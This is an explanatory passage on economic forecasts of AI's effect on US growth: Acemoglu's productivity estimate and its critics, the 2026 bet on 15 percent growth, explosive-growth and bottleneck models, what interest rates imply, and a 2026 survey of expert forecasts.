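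The 23 percent figure has the weakest support. Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated that firms could profitably automate that share of the work exposed to computer vision, which analyses images. Acemoglu applied it to writing, programming and everything else because he had no comparable estimate for language models, and he admitted that this was "not an innocuous step". A firm may have to build a vision system for a single factory but can start using a chatbot with just a subscription, so the share could be considerably higher for language models.

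If the cost of computer vision fell by 10 percent a year, the 23 percent could become 30 percent and the TFP gain about 0.9 percent. Acemoglu called that rate of decline "quite aggressive". Altman later wrote that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, but his figure covers only the AI itself, while Acemoglu's also includes what a firm pays for programming, data and the time it takes to fit AI into its work. Acemoglu still holds that automation raises productivity only where machines are significantly cheaper or better than people, according to Fortune (2026).

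The 27 percent is the average result of two experiments reported in 2023. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that professionals using ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant made customer service staff 14 percent faster. In a third experiment, programmers using an AI tool finished an assignment 55.8 percent faster. Acemoglu left it out because the tool had been trained extensively for that kind of work. Including it raises his estimate of the TFP gain to 0.89 percent. He also ignored changes in quality, although Noy and Zhang measured an 18 percent improvement.

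*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) found in experiments that each year of progress in leading models cut the time people needed for consulting, data analysis and management tasks by 8 percent. Ten years at that rate would cut it by 57 percent, about twice the saving Acemoglu used. Putting that figure into his calculation raises TFP by 1.4 percent. The total is still small because, in his estimate, AI affects only 4.6 percent of the economy.

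Acemoglu expects smaller savings in tasks he calls hard to learn, which lack a clear measure of success or a simple link between actions and results. His example is diagnosing a persistent cough. Without a large record of correct diagnoses, an AI system must copy what doctors usually do, so it will probably perform like an average doctor. He classed 27 percent of exposed work as hard and assumed labour savings of 7 percent there, half the figure from the customer service experiment. This lowers the TFP gain to 0.53 percent. The 7 percent is a guess, since hardly anybody had automated such tasks when he wrote.

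Acemoglu regarded even 0.66 percent as an upper bound, partly because he had not deducted the cost of reorganising firms. But it is an upper bound only if his estimate of adoption is about right.

### From TFP to GDP

More productive firms usually invest more, so GDP rises by more than TFP. If the capital stock grows in proportion to output, the gain in GDP is the gain in TFP divided by 0.57, which is one minus capital's share of income. This gives 0.93 percent with the adjustment for hard tasks and 1.16 percent without it. If AI sets off an investment boom like those that followed earlier automation technologies, GDP rises by 1.4 to 1.56 percent. Acemoglu points out that the extra GDP from such a boom would not make people better off, because they would have to consume less to pay for the investment.

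Acemoglu expects capital's share of income to rise by about 0.3 percentage points. Average wages would rise by 0.8 to 1 percent over the decade, but real wages might fall slightly for women with little education.

AI could also raise GDP while making people worse off. In an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, students valued their own use of TikTok or Instagram at an average of $53 a month, but would have paid $19 a month to get everyone in their network off the platform. Acemoglu applied the ratio of these two amounts to social media, digital advertising and cyberattacks and defences, which together account for about 2 percent of US GDP. He concluded that new AI products of this kind could add 2 percent to GDP while reducing welfare by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of consumption. The estimate is very speculative, and search advertising, which makes up much of the total, may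 be far less harmful than social media.

### An estimate of the AI foreseeable in 2024

These figures are estimates for systems much weaker than AGI, so the 1 percent is not a forecast of AGI's effect. Acemoglu wrote that he could not completely rule out AI revolutionising the whole economy, but he left that possibility out of the calculation. Well over 20 percent of the economy would be exposed to an AGI that met the definition in OpenAI's charter.

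Popular summaries have lost other details too. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nobel Laureate Busts the AI Hype* applies the 1 percent to global GDP, although Acemoglu calculated it for the United States. The headline of Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025) refers to 5 percent of jobs, although the estimate was for tasks. That estimate, 4.6 percent before rounding, includes tasks in which AI only helps a worker, and Acemoglu said in the same interview that he expected no occupation to disappear within five or ten years.

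Acemoglu also doubts that AGI is close, but this doesn't follow from his calculation. In Mint's *The world needs a pro-human AI agenda*, he recalled that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that a machine would match an average person's general intelligence within three to eight years. He accepted that major breakthroughs might come sooner than he expected.

### How the inputs drive the answer

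If AI could instead do 60 percent of the economy's work, firms used it profitably for 60 percent of that, and the cost of the work they used it for fell by 30 percent, TFP would rise by 10.8 percent over ten years, or about 1 percent a year. These round numbers are only an illustration.

| Case | Exposed | Profitable share | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's baseline | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
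| With the programming experiment | 20% | 23% | 19.3% | 0.89% |
| With cheaper computer vision | 20% | 30% | 14.4% | About 0.9% |
| Illustration | 60% | 60% | 30% | 10.8% |

Each input in the illustration is two to three times Acemoglu's, and the result is 16 times as large because the increases multiply. An extra percentage point a year would raise long-run US growth from about 2 percent to about 3 percent, a major change but far below the 10 to 15 percent that Amodei predicted.

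In a May 2024 column published in Hungarian by the news site Portfolio, Acemoglu argued that much larger inputs to his estimate were implausible. Industrial robots had transformed parts of manufacturing but reduced labour costs by only about 30 percent, and AI was far from able to do most manual or social tasks. The comparison with robots is reasonable for the AI he was studying but less useful for AGI, because a system that needed no supervision could save nearly the whole wage.

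### Why the theorem weakens for large changes

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, which leave each task's share of spending almost the same. Suppose a company spends $50 on designing a product and $50 on manufacturing it, and AI cuts the cost of design by 90 percent. The total falls from $100 to $55, and design is now only 9 percent of it. Another 90 percent cut would save $4.50, or 8 percent of the new total, but a forecaster who still used design's original share of one half would predict a saving of 45 percent. Manufacturing, which AI does not speed up, has become a bottleneck that limits total output.

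The formula can also understate large gains. When the company's costs fall by 45 percent, it can make 82 percent more with the same budget, and customers may want even more design once it is cheap. The error hardly matters for a saving of 0.66 percent. Even in the illustration, a 10.8 percent fall in costs would allow 12.1 percent more output. But if AI could do nearly all work, the formula would be of little use, so economists turn to models of full automation, such as those behind the 2026 bet on 15 percent growth.

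Acemoglu's version also assumes competitive markets in which workers and capital are already where they produce most, so moving them adds almost nothing. The economist Tyler Cowen rejects the model partly for this reason. The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024) quotes his view that many of AI's benefits will come from "getting rid of the least productive firms". If a firm that uses AI well takes customers from one that doesn't, average productivity can rise by more than the savings within either firm. Cowen gave no estimate of this effect in the article, but it could be large if firms differ greatly in how well they use AI.

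### New products and faster science

Acemoglu acknowledges that new products and new kinds of work were important to the gains from electricity and the internet. He left those that AI might create out of his estimate because they are hard to measure, and because he thought AI companies were concentrating on automation and making money from personal data. More useful products, such as a tool that helps an electrician repair unfamiliar equipment, might also require new policies and institutions. The companies' focus and the possible need for new institutions are reasons to expect few such products soon, but companies' priorities can change within ten years.

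Acemoglu left faster scientific progress out of his estimate because he thought large advances were unlikely to affect the economy within the decade. AI has since made much more progress in mathematics than he allowed for, but a proof about fluids adds almost nothing to GDP by itself, and a drug discovered in 2027 may still be in trials in 2034. His argument is therefore fairly strong for the decade he chose, but we can infer little from it about later decades.

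Economists also disagree about the longer term. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts work by Charles Jones with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues. Jones expects the parts of research that AI can't improve to hold back the rest. In the Davidson model, growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

### The Penn Wharton and OECD estimates

Other economists have made similar calculations with more optimistic inputs. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI would raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. It assumed that AI could substantially affect 40 percent of GDP, twice the share Acemoglu assumed. The projected boost to annual growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points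 in the early 2030s and then fades, because no new tasks would be left for AI to make cheaper.

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated a larger effect in *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024). They combined savings on individual tasks with estimates of exposure and adoption, and expected AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years. That adds up to 2.5 to 6 percent, roughly four to nine times Acemoglu's 0.66 percent. Both estimates start from the same kind of evidence, and neither assumes anything like AGI.

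### What Acemoglu changed in 2026

Cowen asked Acemoglu in July 2026 whether he wanted to revise his estimate. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026), Acemoglu said he would raise it "a little bit, but not radically", and gave no new figure. He said models had improved faster than he expected, but the applications that firms needed had developed slowly. He thought it would be a "game-changer" if AI agents led to ready-made applications for small and medium-sized firms within two or three years.

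Cowen suggested that AI would add at least half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, as information technology did in the late 1990s. That would total about 5 percent over ten years. Acemoglu said this would be "an amazing thing" but expected only one or two years of very rapid growth in the decade.

He also kept his earlier numbers in an essay that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI's chief executive, promoted in a post introducing a new Microsoft AI magazine, according to Rediff's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade*. Inc. Russia reported that Acemoglu still expected AI to automate about a quarter of the 20 percent of work exposed to it within ten years, or 5 percent of all work, and to raise GDP by about 1.5 percent. Business Today's *AI won’t take your job anytime soon* reported that he called the 5 percent figure "no more than a guesstimate".

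One of his examples was speech recognition, which he has used since 1997 because of problems with his hands. A recent version of his software had a claimed accuracy of 99 percent, but the remaining errors could change the meaning of a sentence, so he had to reread every email. Checking for even a few errors can take up much of the time that automation saves, at least until the software is reliable enough for people to stop checking.

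US productivity figures have given Acemoglu's critics some support. *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, published by The Decoder, reported Brynjolfsson's estimate that productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade. If AI caused the whole difference, it added roughly as much growth in one year as Acemoglu expected in ten. But spending on data centres may explain much of the growth in GDP. Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, and he accepts that the data are noisy.

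Company executives reported much smaller gains in a survey that Klement describes in *High hopes*. More than 6,000 executives in four countries said AI had raised productivity by an average of about 0.3 percent over three years, which is close to Acemoglu's pace. They expected another 1.4 percent over the next three years. The total would then be about 1.7 percent, more than Acemoglu expected in ten years even with an investment boom. Executives may be poor judges of future gains, but their forecast can be checked by 2029.

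## The 2026 bet on 15 percent growth in a single year

Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 1 percent to US GDP over ten years. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen together bet $60,000 that output per person would rise by 15 percent in a single year. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 that it would not. Moll proposed the bet on X on 14 August, and the two sides agreed terms within two days.

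Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its previous peak. The peak is the highest quarterly figure from a year or more earlier, so merely recovering from a recession doesn't count. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and then returned to 100, it would grow almost 18 percent without passing its old peak. Only humans count in the population, even if statisticians one day include AI systems.

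The agreement consists of three separate bets. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. At these four-to-one odds, someone who cared only about expected winnings would back fast growth if they thought its probability was above 20 percent. MacAskill could therefore take the bet while thinking fast growth unlikely, and Moll could take it with an estimate of either 1 percent or 19 percent.

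Anthropic's economists have published a model in which growth reaches 15 percent, but only in its extreme scenario. According to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, AI in this scenario does nearly all knowledge work without supervision, improves itself repeatedly and spreads rapidly through firms. US GDP in 2030 is 32.4 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the "substantial" scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work, and GDP is 8.3 percent higher. The scenarios are not predictions. Even the extreme one might not win the bet for MacAskill, because 15 percent growth in GDP would be 14.4 percent per person if the population grew by 0.5 percent.

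### How full automation could produce explosive growth

In an ordinary economy, saving can't keep growth high for long because machines need people to work with them. Suppose a country has capital worth three years of output, saves 25 percent of its output, and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year. Its capital grows by 3.3 percent a year. If it doubled its capital without adding workers, output would rise by only about 26 percent, assuming, as is usual, that capital earns a third of income. At the same saving rate, nearly all new investment would then go to replacing worn-out capital, and the capital stock would grow by only about a quarter of 1 percent a year.

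If machines can replace people, doubling the machines doubles output, because the new machines don't have to share a fixed number of workers. Let each unit of capital yield *a* units of output a year, so that *K* units yield *aK*. If people save a share *s* of this output and turn it into new machines, they add *saK* units of capital, while a share *d* of the old capital wears out. Output grows at the same rate as capital, so

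growth of output = (saving rate × output per unit of capital) − depreciation rate.

If people save 25 percent of their output and capital depreciates by 5 percent a year, the economy grows 3.3 percent a year when each unit of capital yields a third of a unit of output a year, and 20 percent when it yields a full unit. With a constant population, MacAskill's side would need a yield of 0.8 to win. If the yield were only a third, people would instead have to save 60 percent of their output.

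Full automation is therefore not enough by itself. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) starts with capital worth 2.5 years of output and investment of 20 percent of GDP, which by this formula would give growth of only 3 percent. The yield also has to rise, which could happen if a computer running an AI engineer earns back its cost much faster than an office building, or if AI invents better machines. In the second case the yield keeps rising, so growth accelerates.

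In *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett's argument that the "population" of AI workers could expand quickly and improve as it expanded. Barnett reasons that companies can build computers much faster than people can raise children, and that software costs very little to copy. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that growth models often predict explosive growth by default when AI can replace people at most or all tasks.

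Growth would still have a physical limit even if AI labour were free, because factories need steel, and steel mills need ore, electricity and machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US data on 398 industries to estimate how fast the existing stock of factories, machines and infrastructure could reproduce itself. The calculation assumes that people reinvest all output, so it gives the maximum growth rate for current production methods. Growth would be slower if some output went to consumption, such as food and housing.

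Proponents also point to history. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu argued that growth is much faster now than before the Industrial Revolution, and that countries catching up with richer ones have achieved double-digit growth many times. But those countries could copy existing technology, while the United States would have to invent much of what it needed.

In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, the economist Benjamin Jones criticised how Tom Davidson's 2021 report used past accelerations in growth. If growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, a further tenfold rise to 30 percent may look plausible. Jones objected that the ratio depends on uncertain estimates of ancient growth, and that history shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points. Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3 percent growth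 by the same reasoning. This exchange makes it hard to rule out 30 percent growth in advance, but gives little reason to expect 15 percent before 2034.

### Why the remaining tasks could limit growth

The formula above assumes that machines can do everything. If they can't, growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is one or more, unlimited output in some tasks makes total output unlimited. If it is below one, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones limit total output.

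The calculation is simplest at an elasticity of one half. If every task starts with equal productivity and the same weight,

1 ÷ total output = the average of (1 ÷ output of each task).

When every task produces one unit, total output is one. If AI makes output unlimited in half of the tasks, their terms fall to zero, the average falls to one half, and total output only doubles. If AI does the same in 80 percent of tasks, the average falls to one fifth and output rises fivefold. Average speed follows the same rule. A driver who covered half the distance instantly would still need as long as before for the other half, so the average speed would only double.

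Under Jones and Tonetti's general formula, unlimited output in the automated tasks multiplies GDP by [1/(1 − *s*)]^(*e*/(1 − *e*)), where *s* is those tasks' initial share of GDP and *e* is the elasticity.

| Initial share of GDP with unlimited output | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| One half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
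| 80 percent | 2 times | 5 times | 125 times |
| 95 percent | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. They estimate that work a person could do remotely on a computer makes up about a third of GDP. At that elasticity, even infinite productivity in all of this work would raise GDP by less than 20 percent. Software is only about 2 percent of GDP, so automating it perfectly would raise GDP by at most about 2 percent if the elasticity is one half or less.

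These results assume that people who lose their work to AI don't move into other tasks. If people did all the work in the earlier example and everyone in the automated half could immediately do the remaining tasks equally well, those tasks would have twice as many workers and total output would quadruple. But an accountant would need years to become a nurse, and some people would never switch. So the figures are probably most accurate for the first years after automation, which are the ones that matter for a bet ending in 2033.

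Bottlenecks also limit the eventual level of output more than the speed of reaching it. MacAskill's side needs only one year of rapid growth, so Moll and Ho need adoption to be slow as well as incomplete. If AI doubled output over four years and then had no further effect, growth would average 19 percent a year over that period. Even the gain of almost 20 percent from perfect automation of remote work would win the bet for MacAskill's side if it happened within a single year.

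Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* illustrates how much predicted growth depends on the elasticity. In GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, growth can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and it exceeds 30 percent after roughly 50 to 70 percent are automated. GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited output in 30 percent of the economy would then raise GDP by about 73 percent, compared with 17 percent at their own elasticity. Spread over three years, those gains would be 20 percent and 5 percent a year.

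GATE's default scenario also projected world growth of 23 percent in 2027, according to *Techno prophets try macroeconomics*. That date looks far too early. Even Elon Musk, who often makes very optimistic forecasts, guessed in September 2026 that the US economy would grow about 4 percent the following year, "maybe even more", as The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year* reported.

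### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

To judge how quickly the remaining tasks might be automated, Jones and Tonetti first estimated how fast automation had proceeded in the past. No statistical office measures this, so they had ChatGPT list 150 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the past century, a measurement they called "heroic".

They concluded that machines' productivity at a task had risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, private business would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023, because the tasks people still did would have limited the gains from improving existing machines. However, the finding depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast tasks were automated. If automation went half as fast, the minimum gap between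 machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Their simulations allow machines to take over tasks in both production and research. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of private business, and growth rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075. People in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would be if growth stayed constant. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent and reaches 6.1 percent by 2030 and 9.6 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, so the result means only that growth would become extremely fast until something outside the model stopped it.

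MacAskill's side would lose the bet in both simulations, but a modest difference in the speed of automation leads to very different long-run outcomes. The share of tasks that people do initially shrinks by 1.7 percent a year in the first simulation and by 4 percent in the second. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, growth eventually explodes if this initial rate is above about 1.75 percent. The first simulation is so close to this threshold that growth would approach 19 percent a year in the very distant future.

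Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti are willing to imagine, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The computer industry's past is indeed a doubtful upper limit for AGI, because an AI system that could do nearly all office work might take over far more than 4 percent of people's remaining tasks in its first year. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and Bayesian Investor quotes their fastest simulation as showing 13 percent growth for 2040, not 9.6 percent.

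In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two camps largely to economists' belief in such bottlenecks. The camps don't dispute the mathematics, so they could narrow their disagreement by measuring the elasticity and the speed of automation.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

In September 2026, Moll and Imas explained the reasoning behind Moll's side of the bet. They accepted that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth and that nothing in growth theory limits rates to single digits. But they argued that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at once. They suggested 4 to 5 percent a year as a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, but stressed that this was not a forecast.

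One assumption is that AI automates work quickly across the whole economy. Caplan doubts this because of "hundreds of bottlenecks", especially political ones, such as building permits that take a decade. Davidson answers that AI could increase output before anybody rebuilds much. Copies of an AI expert could give everyone legal or medical advice, with a licensed person approving the work where the law requires it. AI could also guide plumbers and factory workers in real time, and later direct robots. Regions with looser rules would prosper, and others might copy them. This answer works well for advice but less well for housing or energy, where somebody still has to build things.

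The next assumption is that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. Benjamin Jones gives farming as a counterexample. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of US GDP to a couple of percent. As food became cheap, people spent their money on other things. Moll and Imas expect the same to happen with AI, because people will still want personal relationships, scarce physical goods and work too messy to automate.

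Davidson replied that expert mental work is so scarce today that output could rise enormously before spending shifted away from it. He also noted that some people consume more than $1 million a year, while average world output is about $10,000 per person. If AI let everyone live as they do within 18 years, output per person would rise a hundredfold, or about 30 percent a year. He thought this would require little new infrastructure. That seems wrong for large houses and private aircraft, and there isn't room for everyone to have a home in the centre of Paris. His example shows that people would find uses for much more output, but not that AI could supply it by 2033.

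Moll and Imas also question whether anyone would buy the output, and whether firms would invest to produce it. A post on Imas's blog, *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, quotes the writer Martin Ford's argument that the people who depend on jobs for income also buy the products. If AI takes their jobs, sales could collapse. The best reply is that the income from those sales would go to the owners of the machines, who could spend it or build more machines. Governments could also tax it and give it to people without work. Erdil and Besiroglu found that models with investment delays still predicted explosive growth. Income can move to new owners without reducing total demand, but firms may delay investing until they see who their future customers will be.

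A further assumption is that AI-enabled cyberattacks don't destroy much of the economy's value. Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that bottlenecks, or weak links, delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers forward, since damage to one essential link, such as the financial system, can be very costly. A proponent could answer that a fast-growing economy recovers fast. At 20 percent annual growth, the country would make up a 10 percent loss of output in about seven months. This answer works for a single attack, but repeated attacks might lead firms to disconnect AI from the systems where it would be most useful.

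The last assumption is that AI will automate research and so cause explosive technological progress. Benjamin Jones doubts this because experiments take time, a limit Amodei also recognised. Proponents can cite the 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which fast enough automation overcomes the bottlenecks. But Cunningham and colleagues found only weak evidence that AI research already sustains its own acceleration.

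Explosive growth requires all five assumptions to hold, which makes it look less likely than any single objection does. If each independently had a 72 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five would hold would be 19 percent, just below the bet's break-even point. But they are not independent, because an AI good enough to automate research would probably also be good at automating other work and defending computer networks. The last assumption may also be unnecessary, because the growth formula gives 20 percent without technological progress if a unit of capital already yields enough. On the other hand, 72 percent looks generous for economy-wide automation within seven years, when most American firms do not yet use AI.

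### What growth bets can reveal

People who bet have to state a measure, a date and a probability, which most predictions about AGI lack. Barnett made two earlier bets on explosive growth, against Ted Sanders and against Caplan. Caplan also bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and describes that bet in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*.

| Bet | What has to happen | Deadline | Stakes | Break-even probability |
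|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | US output per person rises 15 percent above its peak within a year | End of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% |
| Barnett against Sanders | World output or energy use rises more than 30 percent above its peak in one year | Start of 2043 | $1,000 against $4,000, in shares | 20% |
| Barnett against Caplan | World output rises more than 30 percent above its peak in one year | Start of 2043 | $500 against $2,000, in shares | 20% |
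| Karnofsky against Caplan | World output is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% |

The conditions test different beliefs. If world output grew by 7.2 percent a year, it would quadruple between 2024 and 2044, so Karnofsky could win without any year of explosive growth. Barnett and Sanders included energy use, which would show an industrial boom even if GDP statistics missed it. Caplan agreed to count unusual production too, such as AI systems building things in outer space, and Karnofsky trusted him to judge the result.

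The odds are an imperfect measure of the bettors' beliefs because money may be worth more to them in some futures than in others. If Albanie expects an economic boom to make him so rich that an extra dollar would be worth half as much to him, he should bet only if he thinks the probability of the boom is above one third. The parties to the 2026 bet adjusted the stakes for inflation, which preserves what the money can buy but doesn't account for how much the winner needs it. Barnett's bets use shares because, as Caplan noted, $2,000 would be trivial in a much richer world. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety and similar risks, and he might value that money more if AI were transforming the economy.

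The result in 2033 will also leave a lot unsettled, since a loss for MacAskill's side would be compatible with both explosive growth in 2036 and Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent. However, earlier growth figures will probably give some indication of the result. If the growth rate rose by the same proportion each year, from 2 percent in 2026 to 15 percent in 2033, it would double about every two and a half years and reach about 8 percent in 2031. If growth is still 2 percent that year, MacAskill's side will need a sudden jump to win.

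Bets are much worse at testing predictions of catastrophe. Nobody can collect a debt after human extinction, so a person who expects it gains nothing by betting on it. Under the 2026 bet, Moll and Ho would even win if a disaster ended economic growth. Karnofsky tried to cover catastrophe by including a halving of world output, but the financial stakes are void if he or Caplan dies or becomes incapacitated first, so payment becomes less likely as the disaster gets worse. A better design would have the optimist pay the pessimist now and the pessimist repay the money with interest if the world survives, but the optimist would have to trust the pessimist to save for a future the pessimist doesn't expect.

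### What interest rates imply

Investors in government bonds bet much more on the future than Moll and MacAskill did, and interest rates should respond to catastrophe as well as growth. *AGI and the EMH*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, uses real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation, to test whether financial markets expect transformative AI. "EMH" stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know.

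People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save today, and more reason to borrow. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save too. In both cases lenders become scarcer and interest rates rise. The standard formula is

real interest rate = rate of time discounting + (preference for smooth consumption × expected growth).

Time discounting includes the risk of death. The preference for smooth consumption measures how strongly people dislike being poor in one year and rich in another. Chow and colleagues set discounting at 1 percent and the preference at one in their baseline. Growth of 2 percent then implies a real interest rate of 3 percent, while expected growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. By the same formula, certain growth of 15 percent would imply 16 percent, and an extinction risk of 5 percent a year would add about 5 percentage points.

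Actual rates are far below these levels. The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, and Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, people who expected transformative AI could borrow cheaply or profit by betting that rates would rise.

Rates have risen since. *US-Anleihen* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 inflation-protected US government bonds yielded 2.58 percent over five years, 2.78 percent over ten and 3.19 percent over thirty. The five- and ten-year yields imply a rate of about 3 percent between 2031 and 2036, a period that includes the last two years of the bet. In the baseline of Chow and colleagues, that rate corresponds to expected growth of 2 percent, the long-run trend.

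The recent rise in rates may not come from AI. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the increase in ten-year US rates since February was in real rates, so fear of inflation does not explain it. But investors also expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise its rate in December. The Tribune cites a broker's report that lists other causes, including heavy government borrowing, changes in Japanese monetary policy, and spending on defence and infrastructure. AI companies are also borrowing to build data centres, which would push up rates whether or not the investment succeeded.

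The strongest objection to the test is that investors could see a real chance of a boom without interest rates rising much. Suppose they see a 20 percent chance that US growth will jump from 2 to 15 percent for the last three years of the coming decade, and otherwise expect it to stay at 2. If everyone benefits equally, the ten-year real rate in the baseline rises by only about 0.6 percentage points. Investors give the boom less weight than its probability suggests because extra money is worth less to them when they are already rich. Other influences on rates could easily hide such a small increase. Interest rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't generally expect explosive growth soon, but they can't show that MacAskill's side was wrong to accept a 20 percent chance.

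Unequal gains could weaken the signal further. If only a few people expect AI to make them rich, everyone else will keep saving. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy investors have the most influence on asset prices, and that growth of 30 percent would have to benefit most of the economy. Their first point assumes that the people who will gain most are already rich enough to move the bond market, which may not be true of AI company employees.

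Chow and colleagues also found that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. They acknowledged that they had only a few decades of overlapping data and had not established a cause. Investors can also be wrong. According to *US-Anleihen*, the ten-year real yield reached its record of 4.41 percent in January 2000, but the productivity boom from computers faded within the decade.

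## What economists and AI specialists forecast when surveyed

The growth bets record the beliefs of fewer than ten people, and bond prices reflect many things besides AI. Researchers have also asked experts directly what they expect. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Superforecasters are people who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments.

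### The three scenarios

Participants forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first overall and then under three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. They also estimated the probability of each scenario.

| Scenario | Mental work | Physical work | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
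| Moderate | AI does almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days | Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis drive anywhere people can | 47% |
| Rapid | AI outperforms all freelance software engineers and paralegals, and cuts years of research to months or days | Robots can help in any home or factory | 14% |

A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. The rapid scenario is therefore close to AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, and the forecasts for that scenario are roughly forecasts of how much AGI would matter. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so participants had to judge how quickly firms would use it.

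The survey took eight hours on average, which gave people time to answer carefully but probably put many off. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3 percent of them finished. Only two of the 69 economists who took part came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists they had invited. The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for experience and location, which changed the results little, but weighting can't correct for differences in opinion between people who accept the invitation and people who ignore it.

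### Small effects from large advances

All growth figures in this table are medians for total GDP after inflation, averaged over five years. The participation rate is the share of adults working or looking for work.

| Group | Growth 2045–49, overall forecast | Growth 2025–29, rapid scenario | Growth 2045–49, rapid scenario | Participation in 2050, rapid scenario | Richest tenth's share of wealth in 2050, rapid scenario |
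|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55% | 80% |
| AI experts | 3% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 54% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4% | 54.6% | 75% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 57.7% | 80% |

For 2025–29, every group's overall growth forecast was 2.4 or 2.5 percent, close to the 2.4 percent average of the previous five years. The economists gave a combined probability of 61 percent to moderate or rapid AI progress, which is consistent with their forecast because they didn't expect growth to differ much between scenarios. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–29 were 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. Weighting these by the economists' probabilities gives 2.5 percent. Even an economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise the forecast by less than a percentage point.

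The rapid scenario's figure for 2025–29 is a poor guide to life after AGI, since AI might reach those capabilities only at the end of the period. The forecast for 2045–49 is more useful because firms would have had at least 15 years to adapt by then. The economists still expected growth of only 3.5 percent, less than the 4.1 percent average between 1951 and 1973.

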